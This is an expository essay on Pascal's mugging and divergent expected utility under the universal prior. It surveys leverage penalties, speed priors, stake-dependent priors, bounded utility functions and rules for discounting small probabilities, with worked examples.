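Expected utility can be infinite even if every possible payoff is finite. In the St. Petersburg game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces to a letter of 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, which has probability 2^−n, the player wins 2^n units of utility. Each possible n therefore adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + … . The player wins at most 4 units three times out of four, but someone maximizing expected utility would give up any finite amount of utility to play. The probability of each prize is inversely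 proportional to its size, so a prior that made larger payoffs proportionally less likely could still give an infinite total.

An agent that maximizes expected utility can choose easily when only one act has infinite expected utility. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that any positive probability of playing the St. Petersburg game makes an act's expected utility infinite. Some programs describe worlds that offer the game whatever the agent does. If no negative payoffs offset the game's payoffs, every act has the same infinite expected utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer one act to another. Expected utility also fails to rank a game that always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game above the original, though it is plainly better, because both expectations are infinite.

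An undefined expectation doesn't even give the agent an infinite value to compare. Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, introduced the Pasadena game, in which gains alternate with losses. The player wins 2^n/n units if the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss n, and loses 2^n/n if n is even. Adding the contributions in the order of the tosses gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … ≈ 0.69

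Taking two losses after each gain uses exactly the same terms but gives half that total:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … ≈ 0.35

The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. By changing the order in which we add them, we can make the total any number, or plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoffs on cards, dropping the cards, and picking them up in a different order. The game's value shouldn't change, because the game is still the same.

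An agent with the universal prior and utilities unbounded in both directions is worse off than the Pasadena player. In the Pasadena game, the contributions to expected utility shrink towards zero, and the tosses suggest a natural order for adding them. In de Blanc's series, infinitely many contributions are at least 1 in size, so no order gives a finite total. The agent could add hypotheses from the shortest program upwards, but that order depends on the machine, and longer programs could keep reversing the result.

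The agent might do better to compare two acts directly, as the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed, by subtracting their utilities under each hypothesis and then adding up the differences. This correctly favours the game that pays one unit more, because the difference is 1 in every case. It also eliminates the environments in de Blanc's 2009 proof, because their payoffs don't depend on the agent's policy. But the problem returns if some of those environments are changed to give the large payoff only when the agent's next action is the first of the two acts, and others only when it is the second. Infinitely many differences are then at least 1 and infinitely many are at most −1, so their sum is also undefined. This happens even if utility is unbounded only from above.

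### Do opposite payoffs cancel?

Critics of Pascal's wager have long replied that for every god who rewards belief, we can imagine another who punishes it. Yudkowsky thinks this reply works against the wager because the wager's payoffs are infinite, which makes it easy to treat them all as equal. The mugger's payoffs are finite, so opposing payoffs cancel only if they match exactly.

Hiller and Hasan defend a version of the reply for finite payoffs. In their dialogue, a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for his wallet. A stranger then asks how likely it is that someone else will give Pascal the same reward for refusing. Pascal can't see why this would be any less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The offer drew his attention to one remote possibility, but there were already equally remote possibilities that favored refusing. Once he takes both into account, he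 has no reason to pay.

This is a good answer for a person with vague probabilities, who can't say which of two absurd stories is more likely and can sensibly let ordinary considerations decide. But the universal prior gives exact probabilities. The programs for "paying saves them" and "refusing saves them" may be nearly the same length, but a difference of one bit makes one story twice as probable as the other. Even if the lengths are equal, evidence can make one story more probable. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that people keep their word more often than chance. If this makes the threat more probable than its opposite by one part in a trillion, the agent should pay. Hiller and Hasan's stranger argues in the other direction that a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet. If that consideration is slightly stronger, the agent should refuse, but the decision still depends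 on a tiny difference in probability between two absurd stories.

We could build the symmetry into the machine. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior does this by swapping the agent's buttons at random, so that payoffs for pressing one button always match payoffs for pressing the other. The large payoffs then cancel exactly, but so do the ordinary ones, so the agent has no reason to choose food over poison.

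Matching payoffs wouldn't settle the matter anyway if there are infinitely many. Suppose the contributions in favour of paying are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and those against are −1, −2, −3 and so on. If we pair 1 with −1, 2 with −2 and so on, everything cancels. If we instead set 1 aside and pair 2 with −1, 3 with −2 and so on, every pair leaves 1, and the total is infinite. Hiller and Hasan say an agent may ignore a series of remote possibilities if it can match them one to one with a symmetrical series. Expected utility theory has no rule for choosing a matching, so their proposal needs to add one.

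### What each escape gives up

De Blanc's 2009 paper suggests four changes, any of which would stop the theorem from applying. One is to let utility depend on the world instead of the agent's perceptions. Most people would want this anyway, since the mugger's victims would die where the agent couldn't see them. But the programs that simulate m² happy lives produce an infinite total for this kind of utility function, so the change avoids the proof's assumptions without solving the problem.

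Another option is a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, which is unbounded. He says that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This is true for the sample prior in his paper, which gives program i a weight of 2^−i. The complexity of program i's output grows only about as fast as log i, so the contributions to expected utility shrink quickly.

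It is not true for the universal prior, as a result by Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, implies. Tadaki showed that the following sum over all finite strings s is infinite:

Σ K(s) · 2^−K(s)

Suppose instead that the sum were at most some number d. Dividing every term by d would give weights that add up to at most 1 and that a program could approximate from below. By dominance, these weights could exceed the universal weights 2^−K(s) by at most a constant factor c. K(s) would then be at most c · d for every string s, which is impossible because there are strings of arbitrarily high complexity. The sum is therefore infinite. For each s, some environment shows the agent an encoding of s followed by endless zeros, so the agent's expected utility is infinite too.

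Tadaki's theorem also covers slower-growing functions, such as the logarithm of K(s). To have a finite expectation, an unbounded utility function would have to grow even more slowly. An agent with such a function couldn't calculate how much it valued an outcome, and few people would share its values.

The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. If it gave zero probability to every world with more than 10^100 people, the mugger's threat would have no effect on it. But it would stay certain that no such world existed, whatever it saw, and it would lose the guarantee of learning any computable pattern, which was the main argument for the universal prior. A less drastic approach is to keep every hypothesis but lower the probability of those with large stakes, as a leverage penalty does.

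De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. Every expected utility is then finite, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. But the agent can no longer value every additional life equally. Once it has saved enough people, saving a billion more must be worth less to it than saving one person was at the start.

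## Can the prior be changed so that large stakes count for less?

To stop its expected utilities from diverging, an agent could keep its values and decision rule but lower the probability of hypotheses under which a great deal depends on its choice. Proposals base the reduction on the number of people affected, the number of computation steps a world needs, or the stakes themselves.

### One decider among many

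The economist Robin Hanson suggested what became known as the leverage penalty. Suppose N people exist and one of them decides the fate of all the others. Someone who could equally well be any of the N has about a 1/N chance of being the one who decides. In the mugger's story, the victim is the one who decides, so the story's probability should fall by a factor of about N, on top of the penalty for its length.

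In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) states the reasoning more generally. If at most 10 people can share responsibility for an event, and at most 10 such events settle how someone's life turns out, then each person's fate depends on at most 100 others. If M people exist, there are at most 100 × M pairs of a person and someone responsible for them. Anyone responsible for X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most 100 × M/X people can have that much responsibility. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them, however large the population is.

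If N(h) is the number of lives at stake under hypothesis h, the penalised weight of h is 2^−K(h)/N(h). The expected number of lives at stake is then, up to a constant for rescaling the weights,

Σ (2^−K(h) / N(h)) · N(h) = Σ 2^−K(h) ≤ 1

N(h) cancels in every term, and the Kraft inequality bounds the sum of what remains. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, paying five dollars saves an expected 10^−301 lives, whether the story involves 3↑↑4 people or 3↑↑5. The expected deaths from stories in which a cup of tea kills 3↑↑4 people shrink in the same way, so we can again choose between tea and coffee by taste and price.

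The sum converges only because the agent applies both penalties. If the probability is exactly 1/N, an offer to save N people for five dollars saves one life in expectation, which is well worth the money. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the agent haggles and pays a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. Adding up the expected lives saved for every N gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also have an infinite sum, so they can't form a probability distribution.

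Hanson's leverage penalty has to be added to the universal prior separately, even though the prior already gives less weight to observer locations that take more bits to specify. Most of the N people take about log N bits to pick out, but "the one person the mugger approaches" may take only 50, however large N is. Hanson's penalty, by contrast, gives all N locations equal weight.

Yudkowsky checks that the two penalties are consistent by describing a multiverse in which they would give the true frequencies. In this multiverse, every program's universe exists and receives an amount of "magical reality fluid" that halves with each additional bit in the program, and each universe divides its share equally among its events. He chose the name to mark how confused he is about the idea. A commenter correctly objected that an untestable multiverse can't justify a decision procedure, but the example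 only has to show that the penalties don't contradict each other.

### What the count misses

The offer in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for Pascal himself, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier version of the mugging. Pascal is the only person affected, so a penalty on the number of people doesn't apply, and the mugger could raise the offer to 3↑↑4 days. Yudkowsky mentions a version of the penalty that counts events instead of people. It would cover this case, because a life of 3↑↑4 days contains at least that many events and very few of them can determine all the rest. But the mugger could instead promise a single moment of joy that is 3↑↑4 times as good as an ordinary one. A defender of the penalty would then have to argue that so few events can't contain so much value, which is a claim about what is valuable rather than about who decides.

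Another commenter imagines someone who runs simulated civilisations one after another. In each, this person asks a few people for five dollars and promises in return to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex (10^(10^100)) simulations. If one person in a billion gets the offer, receiving it is no great coincidence, so the penalty is small even though the stakes are enormous. The example violates the assumption that only about ten events determine how a life turns out, since a googolplex of earlier refusals can all affect the same simulation.

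Alex Mennen raises a more basic problem in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. The penalty follows from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. The rival self-indication assumption also makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the number of people who would exist if it were true. This multiplies the probability of the mugger's story by N and cancels the penalty.

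Mennen argues that an agent who values all lives equally should bet as self-indication recommends. Suppose a fair coin determines whether one person exists or two, and everyone who exists may bet on the result. If everyone bets that two people exist, there are two winners when they are right and one loser when they are wrong. They should therefore be willing to risk up to 2 units each to win 1.

The same reasoning about policies leaves the mugging unresolved. If there are N copies of the agent and one of them meets a real mugger who controls the fate of the rest, paying is a good policy. But it is far more probable that the N copies meet only impostors, in which case paying wastes a lot of money. There might also be N² copies, N of whom meet real muggers, or N² copies who meet only impostors, and so on. Mennen compares the result to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. Hanson's argument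 gives no reason to expect a finite population, and under the unpenalised universal prior the expected population is infinite.

### Evidence that can never be enough

The main objection in *Pascal's Muggle* is that an agent with such a low prior could never learn that it was wrong. Just to cancel the penalty for 3↑↑4 people, the agent would need about 12 trillion bits of evidence, each twice as probable if the mugger is honest as if the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky estimates that about a megabit per second of visual information gets through the brain's early processing. At that rate, receiving the evidence would take 140 days. For a googolplex of people, the agent would need more than 10^100 bits.

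In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears a gap in the sky. The agent admits that the mugger has remarkable powers but stays certain that the mugger will not save a googolplex of people. The chance that the agent's neurons would produce the whole scene by accident is far greater than one in a googolplex.

With a penalised universal prior, even unlimited data wouldn't convince the agent that the victims exist. The program for the honest mugger can be changed so that the sky still opens but there are no victims. The new hypothesis predicts everything the agent will see before it pays as well as the old one does, but it avoids the leverage penalty. If the change adds 10 bits, the odds therefore stay at N to 1,024 in favour of there being no victims, whatever the agent sees in the sky.

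The objection also affects ordinary science. In another scene, a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive today could then affect all those lives by causing or preventing human extinction, so a colleague rejects the equations. The penalty doesn't require this, since the colleague could accept the equations and conclude that something will stop humanity from ever using them. But it is hardly more reasonable to be nearly certain of an unknown obstacle without evidence.

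Yudkowsky defends extreme doubt about claims involving numbers like 3↑↑↑3, arguing that nearly everyone who ever believes they can help that many people will be hallucinating. He also argues that the penalty is harmless at the scale of the known universe. Suppose the universe's future could hold about 10^80 centuries of life, and the hundred billion humans who have lived so far decide whether it will. The prior probability of being one of them is about 10^−68. Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth provides far more.

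This reply works if we already know that the future will be so large. What we see around us shows that we are among the early humans rather than the later inhabitants. But this evidence doesn't favour a universe with a vast future over one that looks the same today and stays nearly empty, and the penalty makes the nearly empty one about 10^68 times as probable. An agent that applies the penalty must therefore be extremely pessimistic about humanity's future, even at a scale where Yudkowsky expected no trouble.

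### Paying anyway, or changing the prior

Yudkowsky noticed that an agent with the leverage penalty might still pay the mugger after seeing the sky open. If seeing this is a billion times more probable when the mugger is honest than when he is lying, the probability of his story rises from 1/N to 10^9/N. With N lives at stake, paying five dollars then saves a billion lives in expectation. The agent's decision depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of N, which seems sensible. But the agent pays while almost completely certain that the mugger is lying, and Yudkowsky admits he finds the argument suspicious.

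The calculation also leaves out the complexity penalty. With a 1,000-bit story, a billionfold increase only raises the expected benefit from 10^−301 lives to about 10^−292. Much stronger evidence could raise it further, but never above about 1,024 lives, because the hypothesis without victims keeps the odds against the honest mugger at N to 1,024 or higher. An agent that had seen enough evidence would still pay, since that benefit would be a good use of five dollars.

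Yudkowsky prefers to say that anyone who sees the sky open should question the prior itself. If someone assigns a hypothesis probability 10^−100 and then sees evidence that favours it by 10^10 to 1, mechanical updating gives 10^−90. A better response is to suspect that the original number was wrong, because a well-calibrated person should hardly ever see such strong evidence for something so improbable.

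The mugger can answer this. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the sky will open, and that if it did, the agent would give the mugger's story a probability of one in a thousand. A coherent agent's present probability is the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, so its present probability for the story must be at least 10^−15. Multiplying that by 3↑↑4 lives brings back the original problem.

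Yudkowsky accepts the incoherence and blames limited computing power. A mathematician may give a theorem a probability of 50%, then hear of a lemma that implies it and give the lemma and theorem together 90%. This breaks the laws of probability, but only because nobody can see all the consequences of their beliefs at once. The comparison is less convincing for someone who has already imagined the sky opening and worked out how they would react. It also doesn't excuse an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which is the kind of agent the universal prior was meant for.

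Commenters called the penalty a "kludge", and Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)*, calls it a "crude hack". He would leave the probabilities alone and refuse to pay because a policy of paying attracts liars, just as robbers carry guns because people hand over money to armed robbers. Once the sky has opened, he would pay, since nobody would go to so much trouble to cheat him of five dollars. A commenter replied that without a leverage penalty, the harm from attracting liars is trivial next to even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex of people. The objection is serious if the agent still maximizes expected utility with unbounded values.

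### Charging for running time

A speed prior reduces a program's weight according to how long it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it alongside a variant with a simpler formula:

S(x) = Σ 2^−length(p) / t(p, x), over all programs p that print x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time carries the same penalty as adding one bit to the program. Schmidhuber's version is the same up to a constant factor, except that the program's length counts twice.

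Filan and colleagues prove that the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/t. Every program that contributes to this total runs for more than t steps, so the penalty for running time divides its weight by more than t. By the Kraft inequality, the weights before this division add up to at most 1. Under the universal prior, by contrast, the weight of large numbers shrinks more slowly than any computable function that steadily approaches zero.

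To apply this to the mugging, let t(h) be the number of steps needed to compute everything in world h that the agent cares about. Suppose the stakes under h are never more than c · t(h) for some constant c. Then

Σ (2^−K(h) / t(h)) · c · t(h) = c · Σ 2^−K(h) ≤ c

A program needs at least one step for each person it simulates, so simulating 3↑↑4 victims lowers a hypothesis's probability by at least a factor of 3↑↑4. The same applies to simulating 3↑↑4 days of bliss in one life, which a penalty on the number of people would not cover. De Blanc's first theorem doesn't apply, because it needs a computable lower bound on the probability of each program's hypothesis. There is no such bound here, because for any computable function of program length, some short programs run for longer than that before they finish.

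Filan and colleagues' formula, however, counts only the steps needed to print the agent's observations. A program could print those quickly and simulate the victims afterwards without further penalty, so the agent must also count the steps used to simulate people it will never see.

The stakes must also grow no faster than the running time. Suppose an agent values every possible friendship, and a world of N people takes about N steps to simulate. The number of possible friendships grows as N², so dividing by the running time still leaves a factor of N, and the sum diverges again. Dividing by the square of the running time would fix this case, but the choice of penalty would then depend on the agent's values.

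The choice of machine also matters more for a speed prior than for the Solomonoff prior. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with a polynomial slowdown, so a program that takes t steps on one may take t² on the other. Its weight then changes by a further factor of t, which has no upper limit. Two speed priors can therefore differ by more than a constant factor, and an agent's expected utility may converge on one machine and diverge on the other.

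Even when the sums converge, the agent has to accept a strange picture of the world. *Pascal's Mugging* asks whether someone who penalises computation should think that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop", since a backdrop takes less computation than real stars. Suppose computing the real galaxies takes 10^100 times as many steps as computing a backdrop that looks the same from Earth. The real galaxies then get an extra penalty of about 332 bits, so the backdrop is more probable if its program is less than 332 bits longer. Exactly simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer is thought to take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles, so each extra particle could add about one bit to the penalty. An imitation of a human mind and its surroundings that needs little computation would avoid most of this penalty.

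A forecaster loses little by treating the stars as a mere backdrop, because the predictions are the same. If a 1,000-bit program produces n observations in n² steps, the speed prior's total logarithmic loss is at most 1,000 + 2 log n bits, or about 1,040 after a million observations. The universal prior's loss would stay below 1,000 bits plus a constant. But an agent that used the speed prior and cared about people in distant galaxies would give very little weight to their existence, so it would do less for them than an agent that believed the stars were real.

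Speed priors are at least computable, though not quickly. Filan and colleagues show that computing Schmidhuber's prior to any desired accuracy takes exponential time, and that computing the variant takes doubly exponential time by their method. No polynomial-time program can do this for either prior. If one could, a construction like Putnam's would produce a quickly computable sequence that the prior predicts badly, contradicting the theorems that guarantee it predicts all such sequences well.

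### Letting belief depend on the stakes

A prior that leaves infinitely many outcomes possible cannot make expected utility converge for every unbounded utility function. If infinitely many separate outcomes have positive probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, a utility function can give them values 1/p₁, 1/p₂, 1/p₃ and so on. Each outcome then contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Any repair to the prior must therefore assume something about what the agent values.

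Some people openly propose starting from an ordinary prior and dividing each hypothesis's probability by its stakes whenever the stakes exceed 1. Hypotheses with infinite stakes get a probability of zero. The sum of probability times stakes is then finite, whatever the agent's utility function. Defenders and critics both call this view dogmatic, but it is unrelated to the dogmatic prior that traps AIXI.

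In the ticket example, the agent bought the ticket once the prize exceeded 1,153. Under the changed prior, the third hypothesis's odds shrink as fast as the prize grows, so its odds times its stakes stay at 1. The corresponding figure for refusing is 1,152, so the agent refuses the ticket however large the prize is. The agent can no longer be mugged, but it also turns down bets that many sensible people would accept.

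If the agent adjusts its probabilities for each new offer, a bookmaker can exploit it. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the third hypothesis is true. The stakes are too small for the agent to adjust its probability of 1/1,153, so it will pay up to that much per ticket, or about 8.67 for 10,000 tickets. For a single ticket that pays 10,000 if the same hypothesis is true, it uses a probability about 10,000 times lower and will sell the ticket for 0.001. If it makes both trades, the payouts cancel and it loses about 8.67 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The agent can avoid this by fixing the penalty for each hypothesis in advance, based on the most that could ever be at stake under that hypothesis. Its probabilities are then coherent, but it has to foresee every offer it might receive.

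Fixing the penalty in advance doesn't answer the more common complaint that the view is wishful thinking. We should first work out what the world is like and then decide what to do. On this view, two physicists with the same data could disagree about dark energy only because one cares about future generations and the other doesn't, and it is hard to see how caring about people could be evidence about physics.

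Defenders point out that the size of the claimed stakes is sometimes evidence against the claim. A stranger who lies to get five dollars can invent any number, and has a reason to invent a large one. Mowshowitz distinguishes such numbers from those we can check, as when a calculation shows that a project will save 20,000 birds instead of 2,000. The incentive to exaggerate justifies distrusting the stranger's number, but it gives no reason to doubt large stakes that follow from well-tested equations.

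Experience might also justify a penalty. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has suggested starting from a bell curve for the value of one's actions, based on how much good past actions have done. Suppose the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates an action's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Bayes' rule then gives an expected value of X/(X² + 1). This is 0.5 for an estimate of 1 but only about 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000, so wilder claims count for less. That is reasonable for rough guesses about charities, but the bell curve falls even faster than a leverage penalty. It makes a value near 1,000 less probable than one near 0 by a factor of about 2^721,000, and even a lifetime of ordinary decisions doesn't provide enough evidence to be that confident about extraordinary ones.

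A bolder defence compares the penalty with Occam's razor. Nobody can justify a preference for simplicity without relying on induction, but we adopt it because we couldn't learn without some such assumption. Perhaps we may adopt a penalty on stakes because we couldn't make decisions without one. The comparison has some force, since the universal prior also rests on assumptions that no evidence supports. But usefulness alone doesn't justify choosing simplicity over the many stranger priors that would also let us learn, and it doesn't justify choosing this particular penalty either. Unlike the penalty, a preference for simplicity also doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so people with different values can share it.

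Others reply that probabilities only describe how someone is disposed to choose, so giving a possibility zero probability means refusing to let it affect one's decisions. But on that view, the proposal is hardly about belief. Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility, so dividing a hypothesis's probability by a million has the same effect on choices as dividing all the utilities under that hypothesis by a million.

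A side bet can help show whether people who refuse the mugger really think the story is that improbable. Suppose that after opening the sky, the mugger adds that if the promise is true, a certain outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. Many people would risk a few dollars on the horse at long odds. Someone who thought the promise had a 1 in 3↑↑4 chance of being true would see no reason to make that bet.

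## Should the utility function or the decision rule change instead?

An agent could keep the universal prior and change what it values or how it combines values with probabilities. De Blanc suggested limiting how large utility can be. Others would ignore very small probabilities. Some philosophers argue that we should accept gambles with a small chance of enormous value, however strange the resulting choices look.

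### What a bound does

Suppose no outcome has a utility above b or below −b. Then for any act a,

Σ P(h) · |u(a, h)| ≤ b · Σ P(h) ≤ b

The expected utility of every act is therefore finite, and it doesn't depend on the order in which the agent adds the terms. The proof requires only that the probabilities add up to at most 1, so it works for any prior, including the universal prior on any machine.

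Suppose utility ranges from 0 to an upper bound of a million, and an ordinary stake is worth 1. A hypothesis with a probability of one in ten million can then change an act's expected utility by at most 0.1, so it can't outweigh a sure gain of 1. The mugger's story has a probability of about 10^−301, so it can contribute at most about 10^−295, whether it involves 3↑↑4 people or 3↑↑5. If we raise the bound to a trillion, the hypothesis at one in ten million can contribute up to 100,000 and may well decide which act is best. The bound would have to be about 10^301 for the mugger's story to outweigh a sure gain of 1.

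The limit protects the agent against a single unlikely hypothesis, but not against a large number of them combined. Five million hypotheses, each with a probability of one in ten million, have a combined probability of one half. If they all favour the same act, they can strongly influence the agent's choice, and they should, because the agent thinks it as likely as not that one of them is true.

### Why infinite gambles force a bound

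Decision theorists usually derive expected utility from rules about preferences. One rule, called Independence, implies that replacing part of a gamble with something better improves the gamble. If the rule covers only finitely many replacements, it allows unbounded utility. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) extends it to infinitely many. Suppose Y₁ is at least as good as X₁, Y₂ is at least as good as X₂, and so on. A gamble that gives each Yᵢ with probability pᵢ must be at least as good as one that gives each Xᵢ with the same probability. If any Yᵢ with positive probability is strictly better than Xᵢ, the first gamble must be strictly better than the second.

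Unbounded utility conflicts with this rule. It allows gambles like the St. Petersburg game, which are better than any single outcome they can produce. If we replace each outcome of such a gamble, G, with a ticket for G, every replacement is an improvement, so by the rule the new gamble should be better than G. But the new gamble always gives a ticket for G, so it is worth exactly as much as G.

Russell and Isaacs defend the infinite rule with a story about Lin, who values money without limit. Lin has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game, which she values above any finite sum. A stranger across town offers her a ticket to a second, separate game plus $100 in exchange for it. The trip costs only $50, so Lin sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done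 the same whatever the second game had paid, and she could have known this before she left.

Many theorists use stories like this to defend the finite rule. Russell and Isaacs accept that someone might reject such arguments altogether, but see no good reason to accept them only for finite gambles. Unbounded utility can still be part of a consistent theory. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points to one by Zachary Goodsell that keeps many of the usual principles but gives up the infinite rule.

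The infinite rule doesn't imply a bound by itself, because it allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so she always takes the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that all preferences that obey the rule have this layered form, with bounded utilities in each layer. Someone like Maggie is even easier to mug than someone with unbounded utility, because the slightest change in the chance of the aquarium overrides everything else. Adding the continuity axiom excludes infinitely better outcomes and leaves ordinary bounded utility. Savage's axioms for expected utility also imply a bound.

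### Muggings below the bound

In the comments on Kaj Sotala's forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, one reader objects that bounding utility only limits what a mugger can offer. If the bound is a million units, a mugger whose story has a probability of 1 in 10,000 can still get up to 100 units from the agent. A clever mugger would promise less and tell a more believable story. The objection is correct, but giving up 100 units for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million isn't obviously foolish, and with the bound, the most the agent will give up falls in proportion to the story's probability.

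A low bound has its own cost, which is that the agent becomes almost indifferent to very large differences in value. Another commenter suggests a formula that shows this. Rate each person's happiness in each short period from −1 to 1, and choose a tiny number h. Then

utility = (1/h) · tanh( Σ atanh(h · rating) )

The function tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels off at 1, and atanh is its inverse. For small totals the formula is close to a plain sum, but it can never exceed 1/h. For simplicity, suppose that each good life counts as a single rating of 1 and 1/h is 10 billion.

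| Good lives | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 997 million |
| 10 billion | 7.6 billion |
| 100 billion | about 41 below the limit of 10 billion |
| 1 trillion | less than 10^−76 below the limit |

Once 100 billion lives are going well, any number of extra lives adds at most about as much utility as the first 41 did. The agent would refuse a 1 in 200 million risk of losing those 100 billion lives, even to gain 3↑↑4 more.

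The commenters also discussed a choice between curing 1,000,001 people of cancer and curing 1,000,000 while receiving a dollar. One worried that an agent near its bound would take the dollar. Another replied that the agent should add everything up first and apply the bound to the total. This doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes that are certain, so it cures the extra person, and the bound affects only choices that involve risk.

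Those choices needn't involve small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a coin toss in which heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In another toss, heads brings 10^80 happy years, but tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the upper limit, the agent prefers the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more to it than the extra happy years.

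Bounded utility can also make an agent pay attention to unlikely possibilities. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a utopia has records of an equally happy past, but its historians can't rule out that an earlier generation forged them. Suppose that if the records are true, the world is within a millionth of the maximum utility of 1, so a policy that helps everyone alive can add at most 0.000001. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the records are false, in which case the world is only half as good as it could be and helping a few people might add 0.005. A policy that helps those few people only if the records are false then has an expected benefit of 0.000005, at least five times that of a policy that helps everyone only if the records are true.

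### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that otherwise people will very likely end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". An agent that follows this rule can keep its unbounded utility function and still refuse the mugger, because it treats the story's tiny probability as zero, however many victims the story involves.

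The proposal needs a threshold, which Sotala tries to derive from the idea that expected value is a good guide because gains and losses even out over many bets. Suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, with a 10^−21 probability of delivering. A person who took one such offer every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals and have about a 1 in 500 billion chance of seeing even one succeed. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring an event if it would happen less than once, on average, over a lifetime of similar deals.

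He admits that a threshold of one is probably too high, because it would imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts. A lower figure, such as one in a thousand lifetimes, avoids this but has no clear justification. A commenter adds that someone who lives for 80 years would ignore a disaster that happens every 80.01 years but might devote their whole life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years.

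The results also wouldn't even out if all 1.9 billion offers depended on one strange theory of the universe. The offers would win or lose together, like the thousand tickets on the third hypothesis, and the probability of winning at least once would stay at 10^−21.

A more serious problem is that the agent's decision depends on how finely it divides the possibilities. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of burning down this year, with a loss of 100,000, and insurance costs 500. The agent ignores every outcome less likely than one in a million.

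| Outcomes the agent lists | Probability of each fire | Expected loss it counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire this year | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Insure |
| A fire on each particular day | 1 in 36,500 | 1,000 | Insure |
| A fire in each particular minute | 1 in 52.6 million | 0 | Don't insure |

The risk and the loss are the same in every row. Barrington argues in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that any rule that ignores improbable states will depend in this way on how the states are described. An agent that follows such a rule is also indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below its threshold.

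An agent that ignores small probabilities can end up ignoring every possible result. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large number. If the largest prize is $9,998, there are 10,000 results, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the average payout is about $5,000. The game is clearly worth playing, but an agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 ignores all of its results.

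### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. The agent ranks an act's possible results from worst to best and sets aside a small share of the probability at each end, such as 0.01%. It then takes the expected value of the rest and uses the ends only to break ties. A fire now counts however finely the agent divides the year, because the chance of losing at least 100,000 is 1%. Pruss's game also keeps nearly all its value.

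The threshold still produces strange choices. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent using this rule never prefers a chance just below the threshold to one just above it. The agent would therefore reject a chance of creating 10^80 lives in favour of a very slightly higher chance of creating one. An agent with unbounded values will also give up any sure good for a sufficiently large one whose probability is barely above the threshold, such as 0.000011 when the threshold is 0.00001.

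Tarsney argues that the usual examples mislead us about what we want to avoid. When people vote, their candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning, such as 50%, and one vote raises it very slightly. Neither winning nor losing is improbable enough to ignore, and only the change in probability is small. The same is true of efforts to prevent human extinction. If the risk is 50% and a donation lowers it by one part in 10^30, tail discounting gives the change its full weight. A donor with unbounded values may therefore still prefer donating to saving many lives for certain.

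If an agent also ignores small differences in probability, it can accept a series of small risks that add up to a certain loss. Suppose a wheel has 1,000 slots, and the agent will receive $1 million wherever the ball lands. A casino offers to add $1 to the prize on every slot in return for removing the million from slot 1. An agent that ignores differences with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or less accepts. The casino then makes the same offer for each of the other slots in turn. After 1,000 deals, the agent will receive $1,000 wherever the ball lands, a certain loss of $999,000.

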